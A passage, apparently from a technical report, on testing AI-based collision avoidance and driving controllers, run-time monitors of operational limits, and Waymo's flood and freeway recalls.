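up to the limit of 1,500, where τ is the time to closest approach in seconds. The 100 feet is the threshold for a near collision, and 53.3 feet per second is the fastest climb or descent. With 6 seconds left, only differences up to 420 feet matter. From about 26 seconds, the whole range does. Stefani and colleagues also remove encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which leaves 76,416 cells.

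Their existing simulations contained 1.97 million records but filled only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%). Of the 76,416 cells that remained after the reduction, they filled 2,001 (2.62%). The simulations had a different purpose, so the low coverage is not a criticism of them, but it shows that the size of a data set is a poor measure of its coverage.

Stefani and colleagues report that the method removes about 60% of the cells and preserves every combination relevant to safety. The second claim is too strong, because two aircraft that are moving apart are safe only if the system doesn't tell one of them to reverse, and the tests should check for that error. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed also matters, because the limit at 6 seconds rises from 420 to 740 feet if that aircraft can climb or descend at full speed too.

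The earlier step from 55 million cells to 192,000 removed far more than the 60%. It left out the previous advice, which exists to stop the system from switching back and forth, so complete coverage of the remaining cells would not test those switches. Stefani and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and plan to test the method on larger scopes.

### Drawing tests by likelihood

Complete coverage doesn't give a failure rate, because a set with one test per cell gives thick fog over ice as much weight as a dry afternoon. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) therefore answers DM-08 in two stages. Developers first check that the data reflect the distribution of conditions in the scope, then check that every relevant combination is present. The paper's reason for this order is that adding data to correct the distribution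 would invalidate an earlier check of the combinations. But that check would still hold, since new data can't empty a cell that already contains a test. The bigger problem is that filling the rare cells in the second stage distorts the distribution again.

In Wiesbrock's method, a program draws test cases from the probabilistic model described earlier, so more likely conditions appear in more tests. The program then replaces each category with a specific value. For example, "fast" might mean 50 to 150 km/h and become 87 km/h in one test. A simulator can turn the result into a scene. The mix of tests affects the measured failure rate, as in the earlier example of a sign detector tested mostly on daytime images.

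The model also indicates when to stop testing. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the lower rate that the developers expect. The number of tests should be at least

n = (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good system and approving a bad one. Both are 1.645 for risks of 5%. If p₀ is 1 in 1,000 and p is half of that, the developers need about 31,500 tests. For a limit of 1 in a million they need about 31.5 million, which is why Wiesbrock recommends generating the tests by simulation.

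Developers can also reuse tests that they chose for coverage to estimate the failure rate in service, by weighting the result for each condition by how often that condition occurs. Suppose a controller fails 1 of 500 dry tests and 10 of 500 wet ones. The raw failure rate is 1.1%, but if only 10% of real driving is in the wet, the weighted rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38%. This works only if every condition that occurs in service has at least one test, because an untested condition has no result to weight.

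There is still little evidence for the method. Wiesbrock's 2026 report models a railway with signals, road crossings, a station and a wood, and draws sample scenes from the model, but doesn't use them to test a learned system. Wiesbrock names that test and a comparison with conventional methods as the next step.

The experimental support comes from earlier work. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) reports that test sets built to cover all combinations of two, three or four categories did not reproduce an object detector's stated accuracy. A second experiment tested a pedestrian classifier whose developer gave its accuracy as about 0.955. Tests spread evenly over the categories produced a clearly different figure. Tests that matched how often each category occurs came closer, and those that also reflected the links between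 categories came closer still. Rough frequencies from public statistics worked about as well as frequencies counted in the data.

Wiesbrock and Großmann drew these test images from the training data and used the developer's own figure as the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that likelihood-weighted tests can reproduce a developer's figure, but it can't show that the figure holds on real streets.

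### Failure rates for each mode

A correctly weighted average can still hide a serious weakness, as it did for the car that failed far more often in wet conditions. Wiesbrock argues that a railway system must therefore meet its limit on missed people separately for each skin colour.

Modes need separate limits for the same reason. If a car fails once per million miles in the city and 40 times per million miles on freeways, and drives 5% of its miles on freeways, it averages 2.95 failures per million miles. That average meets an overall limit of 3, but the freeway rate is about 13 times the limit.

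Test driving may not reveal this. The car would have about two failures in 50,000 freeway miles on average, and a 14% chance of having none. Developers therefore need to know how high the failure rate could be after a record without failures. If the chance of failure is p in each mile, and the miles are independent, the chance of n clean miles is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

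(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Suppose a car completes a million miles without a failure:

| Part of the record | Amount | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 1,000,000 miles | 3 failures per million miles |
| City | 950,000 miles | 3.2 per million miles |
| Freeway | 50,000 miles | 60 per million miles |
| Degraded mode | 1,000 miles | 3,000 per million miles |
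| Takeovers by the backup | 30 takeovers | about 1 in 10 takeovers |

The freeway bound is 20 times the overall one, although the car has never failed. To bring it down to 3 per million, the developers need a million freeway miles without a failure. If they keep driving only 5% of their miles on freeways, they will have to drive 20 million miles in total. They would do better to send more test cars to the freeway.

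Even these bounds are somewhat optimistic. A hundred trips along one street in the same week share most of their conditions, so they provide less evidence than a hundred independent trips. Each bound also has a 5% chance of being too low, so with five modes, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 25%. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer has to use a bound of about 4.6/n for each mode. If a mode has had one failure, its 95% bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

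### Transitions and faults

Mileage is a poor measure of how thoroughly transitions have been tested, because each lasts only seconds. If the average freeway trip is 10 miles long, 50,000 freeway miles include 5,000 entries and 5,000 exits. With no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 6 per 10,000 entries and 6 per 10,000 exits.

A pairwise test set can cover every pair of conditions in city mode and every pair in freeway mode without ever switching between the two modes. Developers can fix this by adding the mode before the switch, the mode after it and the moment of the switch as parameters. Four modes (city, freeway, degraded and failover) have 12 possible switches between them, or 9 if a moving car never leaves failover.

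Faults need their own tests for the same reason. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* requires a minimum number of tests for each malfunction, and those tests must also cover the cells, edges and combinations within that malfunction. If each set takes 50 tests and the car has eight relevant malfunctions, this adds 400 tests. Some of them should introduce the fault partway through, since the simulated robot with faulty thrusters did worse when the faults began during the task.

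Regulators have begun to ask for this evidence. In a September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. According to the website GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance for new UN rules on automated driving deals with performance in nominal, critical and failure situations.

### Between the tests

Testing each cell once leaves almost all of it untested. With n = 1, the formula for the upper bound becomes 1 − p = 0.05, so p is 0.95. A controller that passes its one test could therefore still fail in 95% of the cell.

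Stefani and colleagues accept that coverage is necessary but not sufficient. They cite an older model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it reaches the fault, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption affects the output. Covering a cell meets only the first of these conditions. They also note that two inputs from the same cell can be represented very differently inside a neural network, so even covering the parameters doesn't guarantee covering what the network has learned.

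Wiesbrock's method needs the failure rate to be about the same throughout each class of conditions. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the classes until this is likely, but concedes that developers can hardly do so systematically.

Simulation allows many tests in each cell. Thirty random tests without a failure lower the bound on the cell's failure rate from 95% to about 10%, and 3,000 lower it to 0.1%. Running 3,000 tests in each of the collision-avoidance study's 76,416 cells would require 229 million runs. That would take less than three days of computing at a millisecond per run, but more than 70 years if each run needs ten seconds to produce camera images.

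These bounds apply to the simulated car. If the simulator makes wet roads less reflective than real ones, a billion runs will all contain the same error. UN News (2026) reports that the new UN rules require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. A manufacturer could, for example, repeat a set of test-track runs in the simulator and check whether the car brakes at the same points.

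A targeted search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. The program might measure how close the car came to a pedestrian, change the speed or lighting slightly, and keep the change if the gap shrinks. This can find a small dangerous region that random tests would probably miss. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no such region exists, because it may have started in the wrong place. Targeted search also doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't test conditions in proportion to how often they occur.

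Subset simulation can estimate the rate of a rare failure by splitting it into more common steps. Suppose 1 in 10 runs brings the car within 5 metres of a pedestrian, 1 in 10 of those within 2 metres, 1 in 10 of those within half a metre, and 1 in 10 of those ends in a collision. The collision rate is then 1 in 10,000. With 500 runs for each step, the estimate takes 2,000 runs. The same number of ordinary random tests would most likely produce no collision. Stefani and colleagues describe work that combines subset simulation with a statistical model of how the parameters depend on one another, so that the search concentrates on realistic combinations.

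EASA suggests adding the failures that a search finds to the training data. It also requires the test data to share no point with the training data, so the developers have to search again for new cases to test the retrained model.

Formal verification can replace the tests in a cell with a proof. Take a very small learned controller that brakes for a slower car ahead. Its inputs are the closing speed c in m/s and the gap g in metres, and it calculates

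a = max(0, 0.5c − 0.05g)

b = max(0, 0.1g − 0.3c)

braking = 2a − 0.5b

In the cell where c is between 8 and 10 and g is between 40 and 50, a must lie between 1.5 and 3, and b between 1 and 2.6. The braking is therefore at least 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.7 m/s². Avoiding a collision requires braking of c²/(2g), which is at most 1.25 m/s² in this cell if the brakes respond at once. The controller therefore brakes hard enough at every point in the cell, including points that nobody has tested.

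In a larger network, this calculation has to combine worst cases that can't all occur together, so the guaranteed range becomes too wide to be useful. Engineers can divide the cell into smaller ones, but the work grows quickly with the number of inputs. EASA considers formal methods promising but, for now, limited to "local evaluations".

A camera-based pedestrian detector may have a million pixel values as inputs, and nobody has a formula for determining which images contain a pedestrian. Engineers might prove that slightly brightening one image doesn't change the detector's output, but they could infer little from that about other images. They can prove much more about a small braking network or a hand-written backup, if its inputs are correct.

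## Detecting at run time that the controller has left its scope

Test results apply only to the conditions the tests covered. Once a car is in service, a run-time monitor has to check whether those conditions still hold and detect a change while the car can still respond safely.

### From measurement to response

A monitor measures the conditions, compares them with limits, confirms that a breach is real and then triggers a response. Measurements contain errors and confirmation takes time, so the monitor's limits have to be stricter than the limits of the scope.

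Suppose the car in the running example is driving at 100 km/h on a dry road into thickening fog, and visibility is falling by 3 metres every second. The scope requires at least 100 metres of visibility. The car's estimate can be 10 metres too high, and the monitor waits 2 seconds to confirm a low reading. If the monitor's limit is also 100 metres, the true visibility may be only 84 metres when the response begins. The car needs 78 metres to stop, so it would have 6 metres to spare, instead of the 22 it would have if the response began at 100 metres. With a monitor limit of 116 metres, the response would begin before visibility fell below 100.

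The drawback of this margin is that the car also stops driving itself on days when visibility is a steady 110 metres. The margin is also useless if conditions change abruptly. A fog bank that cuts visibility from 300 metres to 60 within a second leaves no time for a warning, so the car needs advance information about the fog from another source, or it has to be driving more slowly already.

*From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta and colleagues) describes how the German Aerospace Center and Clausthal University of Technology derive a monitor from a written scope. One example is a drone with a learned component that looks for people on a landing pad. Its training images came from altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, because people look too small from higher up and too big from lower down. These altitudes are the hard limits, and the monitor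 gives a warning at 25 and 45 metres. A drone descending at 2 m/s would therefore get 2.5 seconds of warning.

Engineers model the scope in a graphical tool and export it as a text file. A program then turns each limit into a trigger in RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. The same triggers can check records of past flights or run on board.

An engineer still has to match each parameter to the aircraft's records by hand, and it is easy to make a mistake. The scope gives altitude in metres above the ground, while the drone's log gives it in millimetres above sea level. In the example, the limits of 20 and 50 metres become 200 and 230, which implies that the ground is at 180 metres. If an engineer forgot this offset at a site 20 metres above sea level, a drone only 12 metres above the ground would appear to be at 32 metres and trigger neither a warning nor an alarm.

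Torens and colleagues tried the monitor on logs from real drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737, which they deliberately steered outside its limits. The monitor flagged violations, so the translation from scope to monitor works. They did not test whether the person detector is reliable inside those limits.

Some parameters are easy to specify but hard to measure. For example, a scope can exclude cobblestones, but a sensor may not be able to tell them from concrete. Torens and colleagues suggest using external data for some conditions, such as rain. They conclude that the learned component cannot be used safely if no working sensor or data source can determine a parameter. The monitor should therefore treat an unknown value as outside the limits.

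### Three kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they examine. The examples in this table apply those categories to driving.

| Monitor | What it examines | A failure it can detect | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parameters | map, weather, speed, sensor health | the car has turned onto a road outside its permitted area | roadworks without cones, if no parameter describes them |
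| Unfamiliar inputs | the input, compared with the training data | a smeared lens or a street covered in snow | a common sign that the model failed to learn |
| Model behaviour | output, confidence or internal values | a pedestrian who vanishes from one image to the next | a confident mistake that stays the same in every image |

A monitor that checks named parameters consists mostly of rules, so engineers can verify it. But it misses conditions that aren't on its list, such as air temperature in the takeoff example.

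A detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't need a list of conditions. A simple one might compare an image's brightness with the range found in the training images. A more complex one might use a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, and flag any image the network rebuilds badly. These detectors usually produce a score, which can serve as a graded warning, like the kernel affinity described earlier.

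Checks on a model's behaviour look for signs that the model is making a mistake. The simplest check rejects answers with a low confidence score, but neural networks often give wrong answers very high scores. Developers can also train several models and measure how much the models' answers differ, although models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. Another check is whether the answers are consistent over time, since a real pedestrian doesn't disappear for a tenth of a second.

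Researchers often call monitors that examine a model's internal values "out-of-distribution detectors." Dario and colleagues object to the term because such a monitor can raise an alarm either when the input is unusual or when the model has processed an ordinary input incorrectly. Developers would collect more data in the first case but might need a different model in the second.

### Testing the monitors on runway images

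Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a vision-based landing task, where a small neural network finds the runway in an image. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

The scope monitor checked six parameters describing the aircraft's position and orientation. The written scope also required clear daylight and good weather, but the data had no weather records. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The behaviour monitor recorded the network's internal values during correct detections, drew boxes around them, and rejected detections whose values fell outside every box.

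Without a monitor, the network made an error on 20.2% of the test images. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parameters | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
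| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught almost half of the errors, but the error rate among the remaining images only fell from 20.2% to about 17.7%. A monitor that rejected images at random would be right about 20% of the time, and the first two monitors were barely better than that. Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement one another because their gains add up, but only the behaviour monitor clearly helped.

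This result is partly due to the study penalizing the scope monitor for rejecting images that the network got right. Every image the monitor rejected really was outside the limits on position and orientation, so those rejections were correct even when the network's answer was too. The network was wrong in about 22% of the images outside those limits and 20% of those inside. Detecting that an aircraft has left its scope is therefore a different task from predicting that its model will fail, and in this study it was almost no help in making that prediction. The study also defined error strictly, counting a box drawn slightly off the runway as a failure.

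A second experiment altered the test images with noise, blur, fog and brightness changes. None of these changes affects the aircraft's recorded position, so the scope monitor couldn't detect them. With mild noise, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of all images. In the heaviest fog it rejected about 95%, although the network was still right in 71%. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare, but they would not be rare at an airport prone to fog.

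A medium level of frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 38.6%. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected 19% of these images, the same share as before the blur, so its four measurements apparently didn't capture the change that raised the error rate. The behaviour monitor did worst in heavy noise, where the network failed on 81.6% of images and the monitor caught only 6% of those failures. Because this kind of monitor depends on the network's internal values, it can fail on the same inputs as the network.

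Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, and better monitors exist. They conclude that the simple ones reject too many correct results to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector has trouble when exits from the scope are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of the moments when the car is outside its scope and gives a false alarm in 5% of the moments when the car is inside. The car is outside at one moment in 1,000. Of 100,000 moments, 100 are outside, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 moments inside. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are right, or about 1.9%. The general formula is

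share of alarms that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where s is the share of outside moments that the detector catches, f is its false-alarm rate and p is the share of moments that are outside.

If the detector checks once a second, the car will have about 180 false alarms an hour. Catching every exit would raise the share of correct alarms to only 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

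Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the score that triggers an alarm, but the detector will miss more exits. For example, a stricter threshold might cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but raise the share of missed moments outside the controller's scope from 5% to 40%. In that case, 38% of the alarms would be right.

They can also require several alarms in a row. The table assumes that the car stays outside its scope long enough for the detector to confirm it, and that each check during that time has an independent 95% chance of detecting that the car is outside.

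| Rule | Exits caught | False alarms per 100,000 moments | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 95% | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Two in a row, independent false alarms | 90% | 250 | 27% |
| Three in a row, independent false alarms | 86% | 12 | 87% |
| Three in a row, each false alarm 80% likely to continue | 86% | 3,197 | 2.6% |

Requiring an alarm to persist over several checks works very well against random flickers in the data. It does little against low sun or a strange building, which can cause false alarms for as long as they stay in view. Developers therefore have to measure how long false alarms last as well as how often they start. Dario and colleagues judged each image separately, so their study can't show how much persistence would help during a landing. Waiting for three checks at one-second intervals also delays the alarm by 2 seconds, during which a car at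 100 km/h travels 56 metres.

An alarm that is probably false may still be worth acting on. If q is the chance that the alarm is right, a response reduces the overall risk when

q × b > (1 − q) × c

where b is the crash risk that the response removes if the car is outside its scope, and c is the risk that it adds if the car is inside. Suppose b is 1 in 1,000. Slowing down gently might add a risk of 1 in 100,000, so it makes sense once q is above about 1%. Stopping in a freeway lane might add 1 in 10,000, and q then has to be above about 9%. A single alarm from the original detector would justify slowing down but not stopping. (Nobody would want to ride in a car that slowed down 180 times an hour, but that is a commercial objection.)

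The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the car is outside its scope. If a storm puts it there 10% of the time, 68% of the same detector's alarms are correct. The car could therefore use a lower alarm threshold during a flood warning and a higher one on a dry day.

### Limits that the car enforces

Some exits from a scope are easy to detect from a map. A carmaker can then block a feature on types of road outside its scope, or print a warning in the manual and leave the choice to the driver.

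Tesla left it to the driver to notice when Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision, was outside its scope. In 2016, a driver using Autopilot died in a crash in Florida on a divided road with occasional intersections. The car had prompted him seven times to put his hands on the wheel. *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (Claims Journal, 2017) reports that Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, but the software still allowed it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended that carmakers make these systems unavailable on unsuitable roads. Without automatic restrictions, it wrote in a passage quoted by New Equipment Digest, "the risk of driver misuse remains".

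In a similar later crash in Delray Beach, also in Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer at 69 mph, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB mainly blamed the truck driver, who failed to yield, and the Tesla driver, who was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. It found that Tesla contributed by failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. According to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020), the NTSB again criticized NHTSA, which can order recalls, for not ensuring that carmakers include the right safety features.

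Drivers can judge conditions that no sensor measures and notice when a map is wrong, which is a reason to rely on them to enforce some limits. That argument is weak for road type, which is one of the easiest parameters to check automatically. It also assumes that drivers are paying attention, and overreliance on the controller makes that less likely.

Ford's BlueCruise, introduced in 2021, enforces more of its scope. It allows hands-free driving only on certain pre-mapped highways, according to CarPro, and ArcaMax reports that drivers can't use it above 80 mph. Even so, two Fords using BlueCruise struck stationary vehicles in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people.

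The NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on the system, and that the Philadelphia driver was also drunk and speeding. Collision Repair Mag reports that Ford let drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the posted limit and turn off automatic emergency braking. The NTSB also found that Ford's driver monitoring did not deal effectively with distraction. Ford replied that the investigation had found no defect in how BlueCruise works. These findings can both be true, because an attentive driver is one of the conditions for using BlueCruise safely, and the car enforced that condition much less strictly than it enforced the limit on which roads the system could be used on.

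Federal policy has changed less than the products. In its report on the two crashes, the NTSB (2026) still found federal oversight of partial automation insufficient. It asked the transport department for guidelines on known limitations, including maximum operating speeds. Shepardson reports that one board member accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership". NHTSA has opened investigations into BlueCruise and into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in low visibility.

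### Waymo and the flooded roads

The passenger in a driverless taxi can't be responsible for its operating limits, so the company and the car have to enforce all of them. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. The Miami Herald reports that the water swept the car into Salado Creek.

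The car had therefore detected the hazard but failed to respond correctly. Waymo said the software might slow the car on faster roads without stopping it. A car should stop for water that can carry it away, even though slowing down is reasonable for a puddle and stopping in a fast lane has its own dangers. This case supports Hodge and colleagues' view that developers should define the immediate response to each monitor alert before deployment.

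NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) covers Waymo's recall of 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, before the recall, Waymo changed the vehicles' "approved scope of operation" to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and map changes. It was still developing a permanent fix when NHTSA wrote to it on 11 May.

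The interim fix depended on Waymo learning about bad weather before its cars reached the water, which didn't happen on 20 May. Claims Journal (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert. Waymo's other internal triggers were also too late, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. A passenger in another car told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the car first got stuck in a flooded church parking lot, where it had tried to pull over for safety. A fallback can thus take a car into the hazard it is meant to avoid if the monitor doesn't also check the planned stopping place.

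Waymo told the newspaper that official alerts were only one of its inputs. It did not answer a question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a broken water main. No weather service would warn of those, so the car would have to detect the water itself or rely on a report from someone nearby.

### When a car does not ask for help

Koopman argues that the underlying problem is hard to fix because driverless cars often don't detect that they are in trouble, and so don't request help. "This technology struggles to know when it's in a novel situation," he said in a New York Times article republished by The Star. An incident during the 4 July fireworks in San Francisco fits this description. A man lit a firework in the road in front of a Waymo car, which drove over it as it exploded. The passengers smelled burning, but the car kept going until it stalled at another intersection.

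Waymo says that such cases are becoming rarer as it expands, and that it aims to handle situations its cars have never encountered. Besides improving their software, developers have three practical replies to Koopman, none of which requires the car to recognise every new situation by itself.

Map limits keep the car away from places where trouble is likely. They suit permanent features, such as a low-lying road that often floods, better than temporary ones, such as roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists failure to recognise freeway construction zones among the reasons for a later Waymo recall.

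Outside data can reveal a hazard before the car's sensors detect it. But a forecast covers a whole district and a flood may block only one street, so a company that acts on every forecast will stop many cars on dry roads. Waiting for an official alert may be too late, as in Atlanta. Cars could also send each other the locations of floods, so that only the first car has to encounter the water.

Remote staff can understand a scene that the car can't interpret. But if the car has to request help first, they can't help with a problem it hasn't detected. Koopman argues that Waymo has relied on remote operators instead of solving the underlying problems. Staff can also receive too many requests at once, as happened in the power cut of December 2025.

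A storm that flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026 strained all of these responses. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half, and that he could no longer reach support. Unlike the car in San Antonio, these cars stopped at the water. But repeated stops are a poor response when the whole neighbourhood is flooding, because each one leaves the car in the storm and in other people's way.

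Waymo suspended its service for the rest of that day. It agreed to pause service before the next storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Pausing in advance is probably the most reliable protection against a forecast storm, because no car has to recognise anything, but it leaves nobody able to get a ride. When Waymo paused its service in five cities over flood risk earlier in the year, Smith called a pause the responsible choice in the short term but said that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather" (Transport Topics).

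## Widening and narrowing a scope in service: Waymo on freeways

Adding freeways to a robotaxi service that has only driven on city streets, or later removing them, changes its operating scope more than pausing the service for a day before a storm. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and restricted freeway driving three times in 2026.

### How to widen a scope

Suppose the car in the running example is in service only in its city mode, at up to 50 km/h, and its developers want to add freeways at up to 100 km/h.

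The developers first have to describe the new conditions in more detail than "freeways", because a freeway can have a closed lane, a stranded truck or a police car holding back traffic. For each of these, they decide whether the car should handle it or avoid it. The car can avoid a condition only if information about it reaches the car in time.

They then sort the old evidence by what it depended on:

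| Evidence from city driving | Does it apply on freeways? |
|---|---|
| The backup takes over when the main computer fails | Yes, if it takes over fast enough at 100 km/h |
| The cameras recognise traffic cones | Only at the distances in the tests, and the car now needs 78 metres to stop instead of 23 |
| A confused car can stop and ask remote staff for help | No, because stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous |
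| The car has driven a million miles without a serious crash | No, because none of those miles were on freeways |

The developers can fill the gaps with simulation, closed-course tests, and freeway trips with a human ready to take over. They should then release the new mode in stages, so that a mistake in the evidence affects few people. Suppose the car enters a closed lane 10 times per million freeway miles. If 50 cars each drive 100 freeway miles a day, this happens about once every 20 days, so the developers have time to investigate. If they release 2,000 cars at once, it happens twice a day.

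The developers also need to decide in advance what would make them withdraw the mode. For example, they might stop if cars enter closed lanes three times in the first 500,000 miles. If the true rate is an acceptable 1 per million miles, this rule has a 1.4% chance of stopping the service needlessly. If the true rate is 10 per million, it has an 88% chance of stopping the service. A company that waits until the third incident to choose its rule will have passengers and investors to consider, and could probably find a reason to dismiss that incident as unusual.

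The rule has to specify what counts as an incident. If five cars enter the same closed lane in one night, they have probably revealed a single weakness, so counting closures gives a better estimate of the failure rate than counting cars. But each car that enters puts workers at risk, and one serious case may be reason enough to stop.

Software updates need similar care even when the written scope stays the same, because an update can change how the car behaves anywhere within that scope. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo released an update between 5 and 17 November 2025 to deal with cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing.

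### Who has to approve a change

In California, a company that wants to deploy driverless cars describes its ODD when it applies to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit. It needs the DMV's approval before it deploys cars beyond that ODD. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, issues the permits for carrying passengers. At the federal level, manufacturers have to report safety defects to NHTSA, which can order a recall but doesn't approve ODDs in advance.

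The United Nations writes vehicle regulations, including Regulation 157, and national authorities approve vehicle types under them. If a manufacturer modifies an approved type, it must notify the authority that approved it, which then decides whether it can extend the approval or needs new tests. UN Regulation 156 also requires manufacturers to assess whether each software update affects an approved system.

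The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, likewise require changes to go back to the authority that granted the approval. Member states can still regulate how such vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services. A company might therefore need one permission for the changed vehicle and another for the new roads.

In Great Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State authorises a vehicle's automated features for particular locations and circumstances, and can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Operators of passenger services can apply for a separate permit, and a service that resembles a taxi service needs the consent of the local licensing authority. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

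These rules mostly slow down widening a scope. A company that runs its own fleet can stop using a type of road within a day and complete the paperwork afterwards, as Waymo did in May 2026.

### From launch to the first recall

Waymo was the first robotaxi company to offer rides on freeways, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. A year after the launch, it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

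The first incidents in the federal record happened in Phoenix. In six separate events on 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo told NHTSA that its Field Safety Committee then restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars recognized and responded to closures.

The improvements did not prevent a different kind of entry a month later, on 18 May, when seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure into lanes where construction was under way. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), one car carried a couple through a construction zone at dangerous speed while police chased it. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and Waymo kept serving passengers on surface streets.

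Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, and the company filed it on 12 June. The recall covered all 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo had no software fix ready. In the meantime, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the company had "modified the scope of vehicle operations to restrict freeway driving".

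The fix followed within days. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, started returning them to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June. The amended report to NHTSA lists what changed:

- The software recognised freeway construction zones better.
- It gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards.
- It slowed the car when it detected that it might be in such a zone, and it responded better to emergency vehicles there.
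- Waymo's staff did more to identify planned construction zones in advance, and could give a car more remote help if it entered one.

Under the third change, the car slows down only if it detects that it may be in a construction zone. This helps when the car is unsure but not when it misses the cones entirely, and failing to recognise the zone was one of the two causes that Waymo had reported.

### October and November 2026

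Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. On 6 November, the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the federal recall report that Wilkins quotes. Three cars then entered a coned-off construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

Press accounts disagree on whether this happened before or after the update, but the recall report, as quoted by Wilkins, places it a few days after. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes the date of 9 November from the recall documents. This order doesn't prove that the update failed, because the three cars may not have received it yet. The June update took 13 days to reach every car.

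A day later, by Rivers's account, a Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were slowing all the traffic on a freeway. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, calls the police manoeuvre a traffic break. A patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to give crews time to clear debris or a crash. The June software responded better to emergency vehicles when the car detected a possible construction zone, but a traffic break can happen where there are no cones or roadworks.

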